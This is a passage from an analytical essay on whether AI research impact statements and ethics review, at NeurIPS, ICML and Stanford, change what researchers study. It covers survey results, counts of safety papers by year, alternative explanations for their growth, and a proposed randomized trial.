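Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and received answers from 23 projects. Fifty-eight percent of respondents agreed that the process had influenced the design of their project, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page. Four of the six respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back agreed.

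"Influenced the design" is vague, and the interviews are more informative. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change. Of those four, one reconsidered the main research question, another changed how the team worked with local experts, and a third altered the project's approach to privacy and possible misuse. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the process to influence their work. Five thought it had changed nothing. The last said it might have changed something, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

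The best evidence that a statement and review can affect what people study comes from an engineer who reconsidered the research question. The engineer had proposed a project on buildings and well-being but, after a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, considered making privacy the main subject, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a change of research question, although the engineer said only that the team "might" flip its whole approach. Their paper does not report what the team eventually did.

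The statement itself may not have caused these changes. Panelists raised new risks on 26 of the 35 seed projects, so most statements had missed something the panel considered important. One interviewee imagined a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology to avoid embarrassing itself in front of the panel. Most authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS statements, so the Stanford process may not have taken much more writing time. The Stanford process differed in that experts read the statements, funding was at stake and the projects could still change.

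Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure applicants' attitudes or plans beforehand, and that a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Researchers outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which should have made criticism easier. Still, a third of the projects did not answer the survey, and the study covers one panel at one university. Prunkl and colleagues note that even institutional review boards, which have a much narrower task, vary widely in their decisions.

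Like the NeurIPS collection, the Stanford study misses projects that researchers dropped before submitting them. The panel saw only proposals that researchers had submitted and the funder liked. Someone who started writing the statement, saw a serious problem and applied with a different project would look like any other applicant.

### Five years of the Stanford review

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI, 2024) wrote to the US National Science Foundation that, by November 2024, the scheme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worked with over 250 researchers and covered more than $67 million in funding. Bias came up in 80 percent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent.

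The letter describes a case in which the written prompt itself alerted researchers to a risk. They were planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the prompt's example risks helped them realise that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, and the panel asked for stronger measures. The team then consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. As a result, the panel developed a framework for handling the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

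This is good evidence that a statement can reveal a danger early enough for researchers to act on it. The letter doesn't mention the team giving up the algorithm, so the example is about safeguards more than topic choice. Stanford HAI also believes that the process influences researchers' later projects, but gives no measurements. There seems to be no published follow-up to the first-year evaluation that measures outcomes. However, the organisers label every proposal by subject, risk and proposed remedy, and could use those records to trace what applicants worked on next.

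### How much safety research there is

Another way to look for an effect is to count papers. Safety papers have become more common, as we would expect if questions about impact had led more researchers to study safety.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The "AI safety" class is for work on advanced models and misalignment. Another class covers fairness and ethics, and a third covers truthfulness, reliability and explaining models' decisions.

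| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share | What changed that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | NeurIPS required a statement |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | NeurIPS replaced it with a checklist |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed the x-risk sheet |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | ICML began to require a statement |
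| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | |

These counts leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They also depend on how authors describe their work. If "safety" becomes fashionable, authors may add the word to the abstracts of papers they would have written anyway, and a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts could count those papers as growth in safety research.

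The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *Still a drop in the bucket* that researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312 percent over that period, but safety was still only about 2 percent of AI research. The analysis of three conferences found 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023, so the measured size of the field depends heavily on which publications a study covers and what it counts as safety research. ETO uses a classifier to identify articles, warns of false positives, and counts only articles with English titles and abstracts.

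ETO's *AI safety* page has newer figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. Authors at American institutions contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 6,772, or 12 percent.

### Why the growth is not evidence for statements

The share of safety papers at the three conferences was the same in 2021 as in 2020 and rose sharply only after 2022. It nearly tripled in 2024, when NeurIPS had not required a separate statement for three years. ICML introduced its own requirement that year, but authors met it when they submitted their papers, too late for it to have affected what they studied. The 2020 rule could have had a delayed effect, but that effect would have to have stayed almost invisible for two years and then appeared just as the whole field was changing.

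The biggest change was in language models. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and gave researchers a widely used system with obvious faults to study. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overtook it in 2023, and work on deception and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Researchers could hardly have studied some of these problems before models were capable enough to have them.

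Funding and jobs also changed. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter on donors and organisations concerned with extreme risks from AI, attributes the movement's rise partly to its close ties with major donors, the involvement of leading AI companies and the popularity of generative AI. At the three conferences, 120 safety papers acknowledge funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. The prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS safety workshop were another, comparatively small incentive.

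However, specialist funding and hiring do not explain all of the growth. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers have a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the LessWrong analysis tracks. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Most of the recent growth therefore comes from researchers outside the established safety community. A general impact requirement might have influenced these researchers, but they also had the same new models to study as everyone else.

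National differences in the growth of AI safety research fit poorly with the idea that conference rules drove it. According to ETO, AI safety output grew by 66 percent in the United States, 139 percent in Germany and 365 percent in China between 2019 and 2024. NeurIPS asked authors in all three countries the same question, and in 2020 all-Chinese teams wrote shorter statements than all-American ones. A conference rule alone could not explain this pattern, but differences in overall research growth could explain much of it.

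The x-risk sheet is easier to rule out as a major cause. Eight papers are known to have completed sheets, while the three conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024 alone. Even if the true number of papers with sheets were ten times higher, it would still be small by comparison. People who write such sheets also tend to be working on safety already.

None of these studies isolates how impact statements affect researchers' choice of topic. The interviews and the Stanford evaluation have no comparison group, and the publication counts don't show which authors took their statements seriously.

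### A test that could give an answer

A funder could run a convincing trial of whether impact statements change what researchers choose to study. It would first ask all applicants for a short outline of their planned project, then randomly pick half of them to answer a question about impact before writing the full proposal. The other half would answer an unrelated question of the same length, such as how they plan to share their data, so that both groups do the same amount of paperwork. The outline matters most because it records what applicants intended before the question could influence them.

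Readers who did not know each applicant's group would compare the outline with the full proposal and judge whether the topic, method or data had changed. The funder would also ask applicants who sent only an outline why they had stopped, which would provide the missing record of abandoned projects. After two or three years, it could check what each group had published.

Members of the same laboratory talk to each other, so the funder should assign whole laboratories to one group or the other. It could ask the comparison group about impact after the full proposals were in, so that every project would still be reviewed before it was funded. A third group could answer the question and also receive comments from a panel like Stanford's, to separate the effect of writing from the effect of expert criticism.

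The main obstacle to such a trial is the number of applicants it would need. Suppose 5 percent of applicants would change their topic anyway, and the question raised this to 10 percent. The trial would need about 435 applicants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, and more if it randomized whole laboratories instead of individual applicants. Stanford reviewed just over 160 proposals in about five years, so it could not run the trial alone, but a national funder could. Stanford HAI has already urged the National Science Foundation to ask applicants about possible harm as well as benefits, and introducing the question for a random half of them first would cost little extra.

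Conferences could also assign the question at random, as a commenter on Jessica Hullman's post suggested for NeurIPS, but at submission the trial could only detect effects on the next project. Without random assignment, the best option is to compare venues that adopted a rule at different times. The estimate would be

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the share of papers on some topic at a conference that introduced the rule, B is the share at a conference that did not, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. If safety papers rose from 1 to 5 percent at the first conference and from 1 to 4 percent at the second, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both conferences equally, such as the arrival of ChatGPT.

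The LessWrong analysis found similar shares of safety papers at all three conferences, despite their different rules. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because many researchers submit to all three. If a requirement at one conference got them interested in safety, they could submit more safety papers to the others too. A better study would match researchers who submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 with researchers who had done similar work but submitted only to venues without a requirement, then compare how much each group's topics changed over the next few years. The two groups might still differ in ways the matching missed.

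The classifications of all 55,794 papers are public, so part of this work could start now. Measuring changes in motives would take longer, since Birhane and colleagues found that keyword searches and simple classifiers missed many of the values people could see in a paper. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) has since examined research values over time, and lists the relation between these values and funding sources for future work.

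An easier step would be to collect cases. Do and colleagues propose that conferences publish reports on projects that researchers modified or cancelled after discovering a possible harm. They could include whether a form, a colleague or a complaint had first alerted them. The reports could not show how often impact statements change a project, but they would give researchers some credit for work they decided not to finish.
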